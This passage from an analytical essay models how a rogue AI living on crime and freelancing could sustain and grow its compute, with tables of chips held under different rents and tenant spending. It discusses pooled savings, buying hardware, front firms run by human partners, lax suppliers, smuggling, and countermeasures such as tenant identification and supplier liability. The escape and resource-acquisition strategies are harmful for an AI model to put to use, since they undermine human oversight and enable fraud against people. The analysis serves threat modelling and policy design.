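With a pool of 500,000 chips at $2.74 an hour, ordinary tenants spend $12 billion a year. An AI that takes a tenth of the four income pools earns $2.63 billion and holds about 90,000 chips. A year later, its position could look like any of these:

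| What has changed | Rentable chips | Ordinary tenants spend | AI earns | AI holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500,000 | $12 billion | $2.63 billion | 90,000 |
| Only the pool has grown 2.5 times | 1.25 million | $12 billion | $2.63 billion | 225,000 |
| Other tenants' spending has also grown 2.5 times | 1.25 million | $30 billion | $2.63 billion | 101,000 |
| Other tenants' spending has grown 4 times | 1.25 million | $48 billion | $2.63 billion | 65,000 |
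| Pool, spending and AI's income have all grown 2.5 times | 1.25 million | $30 billion | $6.6 billion | 225,000 |

The fourth row is closest to 2026, when H100 rents rose by nearly 60% even as the world's stock of chips multiplied. In such a year, this AI loses more than a quarter of its chips if its income stays the same.

To keep its share, the AI needs an income that grows as fast as everyone else's spending. Crime doesn't seem to provide one. The losses reported to the FBI grew about 38% a year between 2020 and 2025, which is fast for crime but slow compared with chips, and ransom payments have hardly grown for two years. Spending on legal AI can grow much faster. According to CNAS, Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026, but a rogue AI could share in growth like that only by competing with the company.

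So the likeliest pattern for an AI that lives on crime and freelancing is a growing size and a shrinking share.

### What the AI could do to raise its own ceiling

The simplest thing the AI could do is save. If it spent only half of its $2.63 billion on rent, it would hold about 49,000 chips instead of 90,000 and put aside $1.3 billion a year, enough to rent those 49,000 for another year. It could then survive a jump in rents that would bankrupt a population with no reserve. It would need little from people beyond somewhere safe to keep the money. But saving on this scale works only if the copies share one wallet, since otherwise copies that didn't save would outnumber those that did.

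Buying chips instead of renting them would let the AI run more of them on the same budget. According to Epoch AI, a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion and has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. That is $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building. Spreading this over four years and adding $1,200 a year for electricity gives $13,700 a year, against $24,000 to rent. The same $2.63 billion would therefore pay for about 190,000 chips instead of 90,000, partly because the AI's own demand would no longer drive up its rent.

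But buying all 190,000 chips would cost the AI $9.6 billion, more than three and a half years of its income. The chips would draw about 300 megawatts, as much as a quarter of a million American homes, and the AI would need people to hold the leases, sign for the electricity, take deliveries and replace broken parts. Any of these people could sell the machines and keep the money. Buying would also make it harder to leave a supplier that let the AI down, because the AI would have paid four years in advance and couldn't easily move the chips.

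Sellers also choose their customers when chips are scarce. CNAS reports that TSMC reserves capacity for customers with a long record of reliable orders, such as Apple, even when they pay less. A buyer with no record would probably wait longest.

Working through a human partner or a firm would help a rogue AI most with honest work. In the earlier example, a rogue AI on rented chips with an older model broke even only if legal companies charged about $55 a job. A real firm could charge the normal price and take bad payers to court. If the people running it kept a tenth of the takings, the AI would break even at about $46, still far above the legal company's $19.80. The firm could also pass identity checks, build a credit record and sign the long leases on which rents fell most in November.

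An AI that works through human partners would depend on people who could drop it at any time. It can't sue a partner who empties the account. And if the partner owns the firm, holds the bank account and decides which jobs to take, the AI has an employer again, so it is doubtful whether it still counts as rogue. In Ånestrand's variation on *AI 2027*, most rogue AIs already work partly for somebody else, sending some of their earnings to the people who launched them, which leaves them less money for chips.

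### Landlords with empty servers

A supplier has less reason to question its customers when its chips are sitting idle. An idle H100 costs its owner nearly as much as a busy one, because most of the cost is the hardware. At the October index price, renting out an empty eight-chip server brings in about $182,000 a year after electricity. A supplier with a queue of ordinary customers loses almost nothing by turning a doubtful one away.

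Gluts therefore help a rogue AI by lowering its rent and making suppliers less choosy, and shortages do the reverse. As a result, the limit on its growth varies more than it would if only rents changed. If Wang's investors are right about 2028, renting could be much easier for an unknown tenant that year than in 2027.

Liability gives suppliers more reason to be careful when the expected penalty is larger. Suppose a supplier that skips its checks runs a 5% chance each year of a $1 million fine. The expected cost is $50,000 a year, which is less than the profit from renting out one idle server and small for a supplier with a hundred of them. If the fine were $1 million per server and the chance of paying it were 20%, the expected cost would exceed the profit from the tenant. So the fine has to grow with the size of the business, and somebody has to check often enough to impose it. If nobody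 hunts rogue AIs, inspectors would have to do this by routinely auditing suppliers, much as banking supervisors audit banks.

Smugglers can get chips past even determined enforcement. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all China's computing power. A rogue AI would not necessarily do as well, because the buyers in China had money and plenty of people willing to carry the goods. But some sellers did find the business worth the risk while a government was trying to stop them.

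Governments may have the same mixed motives as landlords. In Ånestrand's scenario, many countries make it a crime to pay a rogue AI, while some welcome the extra labour. The scenario is fictional, but tax havens and countries that offer flags of convenience do earn money from customers others turn away.

### What could push the ceiling down

In the 2024 debate, one participant expected rogue AIs to lose ground over time as manufacturers and sellers handled better chips with more care. Fast growth in supply strengthens this argument. When the stock of chips grows to 2.5 times its size in a year, chips less than a year old make up 60% of it at the end. At that rate, if suppliers kept every new chip away from unknown customers from now on, the old ones would be 40% of the stock after one year, 16% after two and about 1% after five. Many would have worn out by then, so the limit on a rogue AI's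 growth would stop rising and then fall.

It would fall more slowly than those percentages suggest, because ordinary tenants would move to the new chips and leave more of the old ones for the AI. Old chips also stay useful for running models. Epoch AI found that a leading chip is typically last used to train a frontier model 3.9 years after its release. The H100, released in 2022, is about that old now.

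CNAS recommends location verification, a way for a chip to prove where it is, to counter smuggling. It would make hardware that someone has bought and moved abroad easier to trace, but it would not show who is renting a chip, so it would not affect a rogue AI with an account at an ordinary data centre.

A duty to identify tenants would do more, and the US could achieve much of the effect alone, because Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up there. If the rentable pool is spread in the same way and the AI failed every American check, its sustainable size would drop by about a third, from 90,000 chips to about 61,000. That is slightly more than it would lose in a year when other tenants' spending grew fourfold. American rules would not cover chips from Huawei, which has its own manufacturing chain.

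Cheaper legal AI could do more harm to an honest rogue AI than any of these rules. A chip's earnings from AI work depend on how fast customers' spending grows compared with the number of chips doing the work. If spending doubles while computing power grows 2.6 times, each unit of computing power earns 23% less. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6 times in the same year. If spending doubled over that year, an AI that stayed on H100s would earn about 57% less per chip, though the rent on H100s would presumably fall too. Revenue growth like Anthropic's in early 2026 would more than make up for this, but businesses' spending on tokens was flat by late summer.

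Customers and victims also learn, and they can avoid sellers with no address and callers who promise fast profits even if nobody has noticed the rogue AI behind them. If the targets of scams learn to refuse, as ransomware victims have, the 38% annual growth in the FBI's figures will stop, and so will the growth of an AI that gets its income from scams.

### One year and five years

Over the next year, rents matter most. The table shows the AI that holds 90,000 chips today, assuming its income grows 38% and the pool grows to 2.5 times its current size.

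| Rents by the end of 2027 | Chips the AI holds | Share of chips running |
|---|---|---|
| Up 60%, as in the past year | 88,000 | 0.10% |
| Unchanged | 135,000 | 0.15% |
| Down 40%, as on some long contracts in November | 210,000 | 0.24% |

The AI's share is about 0.26% today, so it falls in every row of the table. Its size probably rises, perhaps by half, but another year like 2026 would cancel that growth. The manufacturers' warnings about memory suggest high rents in 2027, although the unsold servers in November suggest lower ones.

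The evidence that the limits will move outward is clearer over five years. Computation has become cheaper with each generation of chips since the early 2010s, and if rents eventually follow, an H100's worth of computing would cost about a quarter of today's price. Plants that companies are building now will be open. If the AI's income also kept growing 38% a year, it would be five times as large, and the AI could afford about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. With the same income growth and no fall in rents, it could afford about 550,000. With neither, it could afford roughly as many as it can now.

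Those outcomes differ by a factor of twenty, and the available evidence does little to narrow the gap. The fraud figures cover only five years and include a pandemic and a cryptocurrency boom. Nobody measures the amount of rentable computing power, so it is unclear whether it grows with the total or shrinks as large companies take up more of the supply. The five biggest owners' share of the world's AI computing power has been rising, but the amount owned by everyone else still roughly quadrupled in the two years to the end of 2025.

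Profit from honest work is even harder to project, because it depends on how far prices for that work fall relative to the AI's own costs, and the two main price indexes for AI work cover only months of data.
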